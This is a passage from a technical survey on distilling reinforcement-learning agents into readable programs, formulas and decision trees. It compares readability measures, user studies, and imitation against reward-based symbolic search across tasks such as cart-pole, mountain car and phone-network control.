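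Running time is almost useless as a measure of readability if it is measured naively, because a software library can evaluate a whole layer of a network in one call. Kohler and colleagues found that programs of the same class nearly always got similar running times even when their numbers of parameters were very different, which contradicts user studies in which people found small trees easier than large ones. Kohler's team therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that carries out each operation in sequence, and timed all the policies on the same processors over 100 episodes.

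No class gave the best balance of performance and simplicity on every task, so a researcher can't assume that trees, for example, are the right form for a readable policy. More interpretable programs sometimes performed better than less interpretable ones.

These measures are easy to compute and repeatable, but they don't closely reflect how hard a program is for a person to read. A processor multiplies 0.5731 by 0.0213 about as easily as it compares θ with 0, while a person finds the multiplication harder. If size means the length of the program's text, replacing the name "theta" with "pole_angle" worsens the program's score even though it makes the program easier to read. The two measures can also disagree on the same program, because a deep tree is large but runs quickly.

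*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on this work. It distills policies into trees, prunes branches and measures readability by the number of leaves. Some pruning did not reduce reward, but performance fell once the trees became too small. According to the paper, only controlled user studies can show whether fewer leaves help people.

Another approach uses language models in place of human readers. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), one model describes a program in ordinary language, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. The program's readability score, called LINT, measures how similar the rebuilt program is to the original. To check the score, the researchers compared ordinary programs with deliberately obfuscated versions, which they assumed were harder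 to read, and the obfuscated versions scored lower.

Language models have become far better at reading code since 2023. A model that can accurately describe an obfuscated program would give it a high readability score, even though a person would still find it baffling. Using language models to test explanations raises a related problem. The usual test is whether a reader can predict a system's output from its explanation, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, in which case its correct predictions don't show that the explanation was useful. Similarly, a model that already knows how to balance a pole could predict a cart-pole agent's next push without reading the program.

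### What people do with trees, formulas and code

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can run a model themselves. They asked 1,000 people online to work out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network for a given input, and then to predict the output after a small change to that input. (A logistic regression computes a weighted sum and answers yes if an S-shaped function of it is above 0.5.) The table covers the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

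| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the first two columns. Trees were clearly the easiest. The user studies from 2010 and 2011 that Kohler and colleagues cite also found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations.

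Slack and colleagues also tested a measure much like running time, the number of operations the model performs on a given input. In their example tree, an input that reaches an answer after five branchings takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten takes 32. On both questions, people took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Some people needed more than half an hour for a network, and the results suggest that models may become unmanageable above about 100 operations.

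Participants saw the tree as a flowchart and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets, so the study compares ways of presenting models as well as kinds of model. It also covers only models with two to five inputs. For larger models, Kohler and colleagues cite the opposite possibility, that a compact network can give a better overall idea of a policy than a very deep tree.

A small study from 2026 put equations and rules side by side. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 inputs, each raised to its own power, and simplified it in steps. Here is how it works on a made-up credit-card formula with three inputs:

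z = c × utilization^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4

The *directional rule* keeps only the signs of the exponents. It predicts default when utilization is high, employment is short and the applicant is young. The *scorecard* turns each of these into a yes-or-no condition and converts the exponents into 5, 3 and 1 points. An applicant with high utilization and short employment gets 8 points, above a threshold of 6. The *tally* gives every condition one point.

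Thirty-six people saw such versions of two models. With every version, 92 to 100 percent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affects the prediction. Respondents rated all three simplified forms easier than the equation, but they disagreed about which to use. People with a finance or risk background chose the directional rule in 57 percent of cases and a point-based form in 29 percent. Among AI researchers, the figures were 18 and 72 percent. Few people in either group chose the equation.

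The respondents did not know how much was lost by using the simpler forms. For the loan data, the table gives each form's predictive performance (1 is perfect, and random guessing gets about 0.10) and how closely its ranking of borrowers agrees with the original formula's (1 is identical, 0 is unrelated).

| Form | Performance | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation, 42 inputs | 0.886 | 1 |
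| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 |

Dropping most of the inputs barely affected the model's performance, while turning continuous inputs into yes-or-no conditions ruined it. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed each cutoff at the median to isolate this effect, so a scorecard with well-chosen cutoffs could do better. On another data set, the directional rule predicted as well as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), but its agreement with the equation was only 0.744. Someone who wants a good policy can therefore use the simpler program without losing performance, but it is a less faithful explanation of a particular black box because it partly describes different behavior.

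The directional rule is also only a partial description of the classifier. Respondents read a sentence with no numbers in it, but the classifier still multiplies and divides the inputs. A reader can tell from the sentence which way each input shifts the prediction but can't work out the prediction for a borderline applicant. The comprehension questions covered only the direction.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied people who built a small game in JavaScript with the help of an AI coding agent. They understood their final code better when it had fewer lines, fewer comments and a lower volume, a measure based on the total number of symbols in a program and the number of different ones. This supports using size to measure readability. But the study did not assign people to short or long programs, so people may have kept their code short because they understood it. These programs are also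 far longer than a symbolic policy.

### Expressiveness against readability

A richer operator set seems to let programs express more but make them harder to read. The reader has more operations to learn, and the search has more ways to gain accuracy with strange combinations. For example, in experiments by Virgolin and colleagues, the searches that minimized nodes relied more on non-arithmetic operations, even in very small formulas. Similarly, the formula that came first in the search for a theory of inflation had four nested exponentials, which would have been impossible without an exponential in the operator set.

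But a reader needs to know only the primitives that appear in the program, and one suitable primitive can make the program much simpler. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, where the answer depends only on which side of the line y = x the point falls. A decision tree that compares one input at a time with a constant has to approximate the line with a staircase. The paper argues that the many if-then-else rules this produces are only as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

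The difference is easy to work out for points spread evenly over a square. A staircase with 25 equal steps takes 49 comparisons and still gets 1 percent of the points wrong. If the set allows a comparison between two variables, the program is

if(y > x, 1, 0)

which has six nodes and makes no errors.

The primitive "or" does something similar for rules. Suppose an agent brakes if A and B are true, C and D are true, or E and F are true. With "and" and "or", the program tests six conditions. A tree without them must repeat the later rules on every path where an earlier one fails. It needs two tests for one rule, six for two rules and 14 for three, and each further rule slightly more than doubles the number. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) uses this point to argue for sets of rules over trees. To express as much as a short set of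 rules, one has to allow trees so deep that many are unreadable.

The argmax policy for the grass-eating creatures showed the same pattern, with five nodes instead of 28. The smallest possible set contains only the operator eml, and its programs are the hardest to read. A new primitive seems to help only when it stands for something that the reader already understands and the agent actually does. A comparison between two inputs meets both conditions in the example above, but a third nested exponential usually meets neither.

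A program can also be short because it relies on parts that nobody can read, like the neural-network skills in Qiu and Zhu's robot program. Inputs can hide complexity in the same way. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a neural network condenses the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers, and a decision tree chooses the action from those. Participants in the user study work out the agent's action from the tree. They can do that perfectly by comparing the seventh number with a threshold, without knowing what that number means in the game. The tree's node count, operator weights and running time would all be the same if its inputs were readable ones, such as the positions of Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts.

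## Copying the agent's actions or seeking the same reward

A search can score a program by how closely its actions match the agent's recorded actions or by the reward it earns in the environment. These two scoring methods may produce very different programs, even with the same operator set, terminals and size limit.

Wang and colleagues scored programs only on their agreement with the actions of the grass-eating creatures. They did not score whether a creature following the program would find enough grass. On control tasks, researchers usually care how well the program performs, and imitation has done badly there.

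### Small errors that grow

Imitation can fail even when the program's errors are tiny, because each action affects what the program observes next. Take a toy pole whose lean x changes from one step to the next according to

next x = 1.2x + u

where u is the push. Without a push, the lean grows by 20 percent per step. The agent pushes with u = −0.7x, so the lean halves at every step, and a record of its behavior contains only small leans, say up to 0.01. On that record the program u = −0.1x is never wrong by more than 0.006. But when the program balances the pole itself, the lean grows by 10 percent per step and gets from 0.01 to 1.17 in 50 steps. By then the program is far outside the recorded states, and its pushes are wrong by about 0.7.

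An agent that balances well therefore leaves a poor record for imitation.

For agents that choose from a short menu of actions, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the problem to an imitator's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Suppose a program picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of a run of H steps, and never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step spoils H steps, a mistake at the second spoils H − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

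ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 steps in a run of 100 and 20 in a run of 200. A program that recovered immediately would get only 0.1 and 0.2 steps wrong. The paper proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the agent. But this is a worst case. In the racing experiments of Verma and colleagues, programs finished when the network was queried about states they had reached, and crashed when it was not.

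Numerical actions are harder to copy, because a program can match "left" exactly but will nearly always be slightly off when the action is a force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in an environment where disturbances die out by themselves, if the agent and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two environments, each with an expert whose policy would destabilize the other environment. The imitator cannot tell from the recordings which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth policy that imitates well destabilizes one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing produced larger errors than the learned policies at first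 and smaller ones later.

The theorem does not cover imitators that are discontinuous, have memory, or have randomness that depends on the state. Whether it applies can therefore depend on the operator set, since programs with if-then-else or latent variables can fall outside it. The proof leaves open whether a search with those primitives will find a program that stays on course. If the environment itself is unstable, as in pole balancing, no method that learns only from recordings is safe in the worst case.

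Better data can help with either kind of environment. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works if the agent's recorded runs are spread widely enough. If the record in the toy example had included leans up to 1, the search would have found errors of up to 0.6 and rejected u = −0.1x. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and a second one, in which the imitator commits to several actions at a time. Someone who has only an old record of an animal's behavior can't collect better data but can still try the second remedy.

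### Both scores with one operator set

Hein and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two scores. Their operator set was {+, −, ×, ÷, and, or, >, <, if-then-else, tanh, abs}, and the terminals were the observed variables, random constants, true and false. They used it on three tasks:

- *Mountain car.* The penalty is 1 for every step until the car reaches the top.
- *Cart-pole.* There is no penalty while the pole leans by less than 0.25 and the cart is within 0.5 of its target position. Otherwise the penalty is 0.1 per step, or 1 once the pole has fallen or the cart has left the track.
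- *Industrial benchmark.* The agent adjusts three controls of a simulated plant, called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside load changes how the plant behaves. Some effects are random or delayed. The penalty is the plant's consumption plus three times its fatigue.

Companies rarely let an untested policy run a turbine, so Hein and colleagues trained their policies outside the real environments. For mountain car and cart-pole, they recorded 10,000 steps with random actions and trained neural networks as world models, which are learned simulators that predict each next state. They also built a world model for the plant from recorded data.

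The direct search ran each program on the world model from a fixed set of starting states and added up the penalties. The imitation method first trained a neural network policy on the same world model and recorded 70,000 of its observations and actions for each of the two small tasks and 100,000 for the plant. Genetic programming then looked for formulas with the smallest error on that record. Imitation used populations ten times as large as those in the direct search. Each method had ten runs per task.

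On the world models, the programs from the direct search came close to the network:

| Task | Network's penalty | Median penalty of directly found programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | 41.8, from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | 27.5 or less, from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | higher, though one run slightly beat the network |

Hein and colleagues then tested both kinds of formula on the real dynamics. On mountain car, the imitating formulas did almost as well as the directly found ones. On cart-pole, they were worse at nearly every level of complexity, and their quality varied much more from run to run. On the industrial benchmark, imitation failed completely. They had fitted formulas for each of the three controls separately and combined the ones with the smallest total error, but formulas that closely matched the network's recorded actions could not run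 the plant.

From complexity 11 on, the directly found formulas beat the network on the real cart-pole and the real plant, although the network had done better than most of them on the world models. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted by exploiting inaccuracies in the world model, and that short formulas generalized better because their form is so restricted. If so, imitation had a second disadvantage, because the formulas were copying a policy partly adapted to a simulator's mistakes.

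The experiment doesn't show that imitation has to fail on a plant like this, because all the recorded states came from the network's own runs. The network was never queried for its actions in the states that the formulas reached.

### Writing programs one token at a time

Four years later, *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* replaced genetic programming with a neural network that writes programs. The network chooses tokens from a library made up of a fixed operator set (the arithmetic operations and functions such as sine and the logarithm) and its terminals (constants and the observed variables).

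The generator writes each expression tree from the top down. For 10 × θ + ω, it would produce the tokens +, ×, 10, θ, ω in that order. The + opens two branches. The × fills the first and opens two more, which 10 and θ close, and ω closes the last. The generator is a recurrent network, so it keeps a memory of what it has written. At each step it gives every token in the library a probability, and the computer draws one.

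The computer then runs the finished program in the environment and uses the reward to train the generator. Ordinary training would raise the average reward of all the programs it writes. But a search needs only one good program, so the average doesn't matter much. The method therefore uses a risk-seeking rule, which learns only from the best programs in each batch. If R_ε is the reward that separates the best fraction ε from the rest, the generator's weights move in the direction

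Σ (R − R_ε) × ∇ log(probability of the program)

where the sum covers only programs with reward R above R_ε. With ε = 0.05 and a batch of 1,000, the 50 best programs become more likely and the other 950 have no effect, however bad they are. A generator trained this way can afford to take chances. To keep it from settling too early, the method also includes a bonus for varied choices and adjusts the probabilities with which the generator starts.

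When a task has several actions, a search that scores whole runs is difficult because the number of program combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Anchoring* avoids this by searching for one action's program at a time. For example, Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three joints, all controlled at first by a neural network that can already hop. The search looks for a program for the first joint while the network moves the other two, and scores each candidate by the whole robot's reward. It then fixes that program and searches for the second joint's program while the network moves only the third. After the third search, programs control all three joints. With S possible programs per joint, the search faces 3 × S candidates instead of S³.

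The programs don't have to act like the network, although the paper describes anchoring as distillation. The network keeps the robot upright during the search, and a program that moves the first joint quite differently is acceptable if it earns a higher reward.

For comparison, the researchers also tried plain imitation. They recorded observations and actions from the best available network on each task and searched for the formula with the lowest error for each action. The table shows the average rewards Guo, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (2023), next to those of the best of seven kinds of neural network policy.

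| Task | Imitation | Direct search | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 95.2 | 99.1 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | −1,207 | −155 | −145 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | −19 | 892 | 893 |
| Lunar lander | 56 | 261 | 277 |
| Hopper | 47 | 2,122 | 2,744 |
| Bipedal walker | −111 | 312 | 314 |

With rewards rescaled to make the tasks comparable, imitation averaged 0.07 and direct search 0.96. Mountain car is again the exception, and imitation even beat six of the seven networks there. Imitation probably did well because the car can recover from mistakes. If it pushes the wrong way, it rolls back into the valley and can try again, whereas a fallen pole stays down.

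The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two methods differed in more than their scores. Imitation used data from 1,000 runs per task. Direct search used two million runs on the tasks with one action and 400,000 on the others, and it kept the best result from three searches per action. The imitation data also included none of the formulas' own mistakes, and the search chose these formulas by error alone, even though one with a slightly larger error might have stayed upright much longer.

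The original paper reports that its formulas beat all seven kinds of network in average rank. Guo and colleagues used the best of three runs for the networks as well, and in their comparison the same formulas rank behind three of the seven kinds.

### Gradients in place of trial and error

Guo and colleagues reduced the number of runs, which had reached two million for a formula like 10θ + ω, by making the choice of operators part of ordinary neural network training. Each layer of their *symbolic network* forms weighted sums of its inputs, which provide + and −, and passes them through fixed operators such as sine, cosine, the exponential, the logarithm, × and ÷. Later layers can also use the original observations and the results of all earlier layers.

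The network starts as one very long formula. To shorten it, the method gives every connection a probability of staying. Each training step samples which connections to keep, then uses gradient descent to adjust both the weights and the probabilities. A penalty on the sum of the probabilities gradually removes connections, and the remaining formula is the policy.

This took 500 runs on each of the five tasks with one action and 1,000 to 3,000 on the other three. Guo and colleagues' claim that their method needs thousands of times fewer runs than the 2021 search is true for the one-action tasks, where the factor is 4,000, but not for Hopper, where it is about 130. The rewards were higher than those of the 2021 search on four tasks, equal on cart-pole and lower on three. The method did not need a trained network as an anchor. Replacing its way of removing connections with the more common penalty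 on the size of the weights reduced the bipedal walker's reward from 309 to 7.

The formulas are longer, however, averaging 12.9 symbols per action, compared with 8.3 for the 2021 search. One of the three Hopper formulas has an exponential of a product of two sums in both its numerator and its denominator, and few people would find it readable.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024), in *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, found a way to score programs by their actions and still aim for reward. They train a *critic*, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. (They use two and average them.) The search then repeats these steps:

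1. The best program so far acts in the environment, and the critic learns from the results.
2. The computer takes the program's actions in a batch of states and changes each one slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. It does this up to 50 times, and stops if the actions drift too far from the program's own.
3. Genetic programming evolves programs whose actions are close to the improved ones.

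The programs therefore imitate an improved version of their own behavior, in states they have actually reached. This avoids the problem of learning from an expert that performs too well to ever show how to recover from mistakes. With the critic, the search also doesn't have to run every candidate in the environment.

So far the evidence comes from one small task, in which a point must reach the corner of a square while avoiding a forbidden area in the middle. The programs got about the same reward as a neural network. They needed roughly a tenth as many steps in the environment as ordinary genetic programming, though more than the network. But of the four programs that Deproost and colleagues plotted, two tended to enter the forbidden area from the right.

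One of these two programs sets the horizontal step to −exp(x), where x is the horizontal position. Because x runs from 0 to 1, −exp(x) is never above −1, which is the largest allowed step to the left. The program therefore always goes left at full speed, whatever the position. The scoring rule may explain why x appears at all, because it multiplies a program's fitness by the share of observed variables that the program contains.

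### Replacing an agent or describing it

Reward is the right score for an engineer who wants a controller that a person can check, and the results above favor direct search. These results are much less informative about how to explain a particular agent, because programs that earn similar rewards can behave very differently.

Mountain car shows this well. The 2021 formula pushes gently on rightward swings and coasts on leftward ones. Guo and colleagues' formula for the same task is

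a = 8.06 × sin(9.73 × s₂ − 0.18) + 1.26

where s₂ is the velocity. The push can't exceed 1 in either direction, so this amounts to full force to the right at velocities above about 0.015 and full force to the left below about −0.011. Both cars reach the top, with rewards of 99.1 and 94.0. Yet on nearly every leftward swing one car coasts while the other pushes as hard as it can. If the aim were to explain one of these cars, the other's formula would be wrong about half the time, and the reward would give little hint of it.

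Formula length doesn't settle the question either. On the double pendulum, Guo and colleagues count one symbol in the 2021 formula, which earns a reward of 9,150, and 15 in their own, which earns 9,360.

The formulas that beat the network in Hein and colleagues' experiments show why reward can be a poor test of an explanation. If the network had learned to exploit errors in the world model, an explanation of the network should include that behavior, but a formula that does better on the real plant has left it out.

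A search for reward can still find the right description if there is essentially one good way to do the task. Cart-pole experiments give some support for this. The ten direct searches by Hein and colleagues selected the same variables, with roughly the same ratios between their coefficients. When Guo and colleagues trained formulas for poles of different lengths, the coefficients on the lean and the angular velocity tended to rise with the length. These results are useful for understanding how to balance poles, but they describe a given agent only if it is good at the task and has no habits of its own.

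The opposite mistake is to dismiss a program as an explanation because it earns little reward. In the toy pole environment, suppose the agent pushes with u = −0.21x, just enough to shrink the lean by 1 percent per step. A search that returns u = −0.19x has the right form and nearly the right coefficient, but the lean now grows by 1 percent per step and after 500 steps is 145 times as large as at the start. This program fails when judged by reward, but a reader would learn nearly everything about the agent from it.

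That defense doesn't cover every failed imitation. A reader of the earlier program, u = −0.1x, would think the agent barely reacts to the lean, when it actually pushes with −0.7x. The program's fall revealed a real error in the description that hadn't shown up in the record. So a low reward is a sign that the program and the agent differ somewhere important, but a reader can't tell from the reward whether the difference is a rounded coefficient or the whole strategy.

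A more informative test is to run the program, collect the states it reaches, and query the agent for its action in each. Reporting fidelity on those states alongside fidelity on the original record would separate the two cases. With only a fixed record, the program's reward or path may be the only available check.

### Making imitation work better

A formula can still fail when the student acts during training and the agent is asked what it would do in the states the student reaches. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) distilled neural networks that make a simulated four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound. The network and its student took turns controlling the robot. The network chose every action at first, but only every eighth action by the end. Its preferred action was recorded in every state, for a total of ten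 minutes of simulated movement per gait.

Formulas were compared with two kinds of model that add up many small decision trees or learned curves. The formulas used sine, tanh, square, cube, +, − and ×, and had a complexity of up to 90. R² measures the fit, and is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Student | R² across the four gaits | Alone in control |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based models | 0.95 to 0.99 | stable for the whole test |
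| Formulas | 0.66 to 0.73 | failed within a few strides |

The tree-based models learned from data gathered in the same way, so the data can't fully explain why the formulas failed. Either the operator set doesn't suit these networks or the search was too short. Acero and Li tried several sets and reported the best one, and they suspect that more search would help. The students also never trained on states from a run without the network's help.

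Surprisingly, a controller that alternated between the network's actions and the formulas' actions earned 12 percent more reward than the network alone at pacing and 10 percent more at bounding. The formulas account for about 70 percent of the variation in the network's actions, yet using them raised the reward. This is another reason not to treat reward as a measure of how closely a student copies the network.

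Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, approached the mismatch from the network's side. Neural networks often fit their data with steep local slopes that a short formula can't follow. Dhar and colleagues therefore trained networks with a penalty on steepness:

loss = prediction error + λ × average squared slope

where the slopes are those of the output with respect to each input, measured at the training points. A second version penalizes how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, which limits the slope everywhere.

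They tested this on 20 data sets, with 50 trials on each and the operator set {+, −, ×, ÷}. None of the tasks involved an agent. R² on new data was higher than for formulas distilled from ordinary networks, by an average of 0.053 with the slope penalty and 0.036 with the layer penalty. The slope penalty helped on every data set, but three accounted for more than half the total gain, and the median gain was about 0.03.

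Dhar and colleagues describe the network's loss of accuracy as small and controlled, but in their example on California house prices, a penalty of λ = 0.3 reduced the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56. That may be acceptable for someone who only wants a good formula. The method has a more basic problem as a way to explain an existing agent, because it requires training a new, smoother network, and the formula describes that network instead of the agent. Some of the agent's behavior may depend on the slopes that the penalty removed.

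An easier change is to choose a different program from the Pareto front at the end of the search. PySR can pick one automatically by weighing accuracy against complexity. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, consistently got better results by ignoring complexity and taking the formula with the smallest error. They were distilling learned training rules, which determine how an agent's network changes as it learns, rather than policies. But like a policy, a training rule acts on the results of its own earlier outputs, so small errors can add up. The comparison is worth repeating with policies.

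Choosing the formula with the closest fit didn't help when the rule had many inputs. With about 20, the search returned formulas that were almost constant. The formula with the smallest error is also always the most complex one on the Pareto front of error and complexity. Goldie and colleagues rated their distilled formulas only medium for interpretability because the many constants obscured what the formulas did.

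## What the programs have shown about learned policies

Nobody designed the behavior of Wang and colleagues' grass-eating creatures, so they are good subjects for an explanation. Each creature steers with a neural network of 300 weights that takes in eleven numbers between 0 and 1: the grass in four directions and underfoot, the nearness of other creatures in four directions, and the creature's own energy and age. Creatures that find enough grass live longer and breed, and their offspring inherit the weights with small random changes.

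Wang and colleagues kept 243 of the about 5.6 million creatures that lived in the 1,024 simulations of their November 2026 study. To be included, a creature had to live at least 105 time steps, choose the action with the largest energy gain at least 75 percent of the time, and vary its actions. The sample therefore consists of creatures that mostly go where the food is. A short formula can easily express that behavior, but the behavior of the excluded creatures may be harder to describe.

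The primitives take from one input (absolute value, for example) to five (argmax), and the terminals are the eleven network inputs and the constants from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to write a formula from 64 examples of inputs and actions, instead of searching the possible formulas separately for each creature. The training data were 450,100 random formulas and the actions they gave, so the transformer was given no data from the creatures until the test.

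The method took 0.63 seconds per creature, or 4.08 seconds when it kept the five most promising unfinished formulas at each step instead of one. Both versions matched the creatures more accurately, on average, than a genetic search limited to 45 minutes per creature. Training took about 28 hours, so the method saves time overall only after about 37 creatures. It is also limited to one operator set, since adding a primitive would mean generating new formulas and training again.

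### A creature that goes by its age

The formula that sends one long-lived creature down once its age exceeds the grass to the left, up and right came from a preliminary experiment:

argmax(g_left, g_up, g_right, age)

The formula got three of 512 random inputs wrong. The creature moved right on all three, while the formula gave left twice and up once.

Under the formula, the creature moves down more often as it ages, whether or not there is grass in that direction. If the three amounts of grass are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that all three are below an age of a is a³, so the creature moves down in 0.8 percent of cases at age 0.2, 12.5 percent at age 0.5 and 73 percent at age 0.9.

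Wang and colleagues paraphrase the formula but don't suggest why age would influence the creature's downward moves. Perhaps it does so because grass grows back more slowly as the simulation goes on, so an older creature more often stands on grazed land, and walking steadily in one direction takes it somewhere new. Or the rule may come from a chance mutation that did the creature no harm, since it lived for 434 time steps. Counting its downward moves at each age would help to show whether the rule mattered during its life.

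Wang and colleagues also fitted decision trees with at most 5, 10 and 20 branchings. The accuracy advantage they state is over the genetic searches. Against the trees they argue from readability, because a reader has to trace even a tree with five branchings path by path. User studies have found small trees easier to follow than equations, so this argument won't hold for every policy. It is a good one here, because a tree that compares one input at a time with a constant suits this creature badly. Take this tree:

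- if age is above 0.7, go down;
- otherwise, if the grass to the left is above 0.7, go left;
- otherwise, if the grass upward is above 0.7, go up;
- otherwise, go right.

The tree agrees with the argmax formula on 63 percent of random inputs, and 0.7 is about the best cutoff for a tree of this form. More splits would raise the agreement rate but make the tree longer.

### Random inputs and lived ones

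Random inputs are very different from what the creatures encounter. In the main experiment, the map has 68 × 68 cells, breeding stops at 61 creatures, and a creature sees seven cells in each direction. If creatures were spread evenly over the map, a creature would see another in a given direction about 9 percent of the time, and in all four directions less than once in 10,000 steps. In the random inputs, there is almost always something in all four directions. A formula can therefore lose points for misdescribing how a creature reacts to crowds it will almost never see.

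Errors in common situations may not affect a program's test score. For example, a young, hungry creature on bare ground has energy, age and four grass readings all below 0.1. Only one random input in a million looks like that, so a test on 512 of them will almost certainly miss it, though a creature could spend much of its short life that way.

An advantage of random inputs is that they separate variables that move together in a creature's life. Age hardly changes in 20 steps, so a short record of a creature's life could not distinguish the formula above from one with a constant in place of age. Wang and colleagues report fidelity on random inputs, and reporting it on inputs from life as well would be more informative.

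### Formulas and rules for a phone network

In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled two trained agents that run a mobile phone network. The network follows the Open RAN design, which lets outside software control the base stations. One agent divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, and the other decides when a phone should switch to a neighboring cell. The tests used a real indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones.

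For the first agent, the operator set was {+, −, ×, ÷, log, exp}, which they kept small so that the formulas would run fast enough. The terminals are "concepts" instead of raw measurements. An expert names each concept and lists the measurements it may use, and a small neural network condenses those measurements into a number from 0 to 1. With D for broadband demand, S for stress on traffic that needs short delays, L for load and Q for channel quality, one set of formulas was:

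broadband = log(1 + D) + 1.32Q + 0.62DQ − 1.86L − 0.45S

short-delay traffic = 1.74S + 1.26S² + 0.62SL − 0.74Q

simple devices = 1/(1.42 + D + S) − 0.36 log(1 + L) + 0.23Q

The S² term shows that extra stress has a larger effect when stress is already high, and the fraction shows that simple devices get less as the demands of the other two grow. A later step has to turn the outputs into a valid allocation. With all four concepts at 0.5, the outputs are 0.07, 0.97 and 0.38, which add up to 1.42 rather than 1, and with no stress the second is negative.

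The second agent has only two options, so Lu and colleagues used comparisons, "and" and if-then-else:

1. If the neighbor's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47, switch.
2. Otherwise, if the current signal is below 0.32 and the neighbor's is above 0.58, switch.
3. Otherwise, if service problems are above 0.50, the neighbor's signal is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42, switch.
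4. Otherwise, stay.

The rules overlap, but a reader can work out what each one adds, which would be very hard to do from the original network's weights. Whenever the second condition holds, the neighbor's signal is better by at least 0.26, so the first rule would already have applied unless the neighboring cell was busy. The second rule therefore adds the case of leaving a very weak cell even for a busy one. The third rule can matter only when the neighbor's advantage is 0.12 or less, which puts the current signal above 0.51, so it covers a phone with a decent signal but bad service.

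The programs earned 78 percent of the original agent's reward on the first task and 87 percent on the second. These figures measure how well the programs performed, not how closely they matched the agent's decisions. They also reflect a safety step that corrects invalid actions and replaces risky ones with stored decisions that had turned out well in similar conditions. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time, as reported by Lu and colleagues. Rewards are relative to the original agent's, and size is the number of symbols in the program.

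| Version | Capacity: reward | Capacity: size | Switching: reward | Switching: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.78 | 56 | 0.87 | 26 |
| Weighted sums of the concepts | 0.74 | 34 | 0.79 | 30 |
| Neural network on the concepts | 0.87 | 3,217 | 0.87 | 2,105 |
| Raw measurements, no concepts | 0.58 | 78 | 0.54 | 44 |
| No safety step | 0.62 | 56 | 0.81 | 26 |

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of operators. On the capacity task, plain weighted sums earned 0.04 less than formulas with logarithms, products and quotients, although they missed the delay target in 9.8 percent of checks, compared with 0.6 percent. Formulas that used raw measurements instead of concepts earned 0.20 less. The comparison with decision trees is therefore hard to interpret, because the trees did much worse than the formulas despite having many more nodes, but they also had to work from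 raw measurements.

Since so much depends on the concepts, a reader has to trust their names. The concept networks were trained only to make a weighted sum of the concepts reproduce the agent's output, so the concept named "load" need not rise with actual load. Lu and colleagues checked afterward which measurements changed each concept and in which direction. The directions fit the names. They also found that each concept responded only to its own measurements, which the design guarantees by giving it no others.

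### Explaining a few steps at a time

A program can cover only part of a policy. In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016), Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin proposed short programs that explain a single yes-or-no prediction of a black box. Their prototype used simulated annealing, which randomly grew, shrank or replaced parts of an expression tree and became less likely to accept a change for the worse as the search went on.

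Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, explained stretches of an agent's path through a maze. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch and can go forward, turn left or turn right. The primitives look up a cell, compare its contents with a wall, an empty cell or the goal, check which way the agent faces, and combine conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "if". All of them are typed, so a program can't compare a direction with a wall. One program the search can build is:

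if the cell in front is a wall, turn left; otherwise go forward

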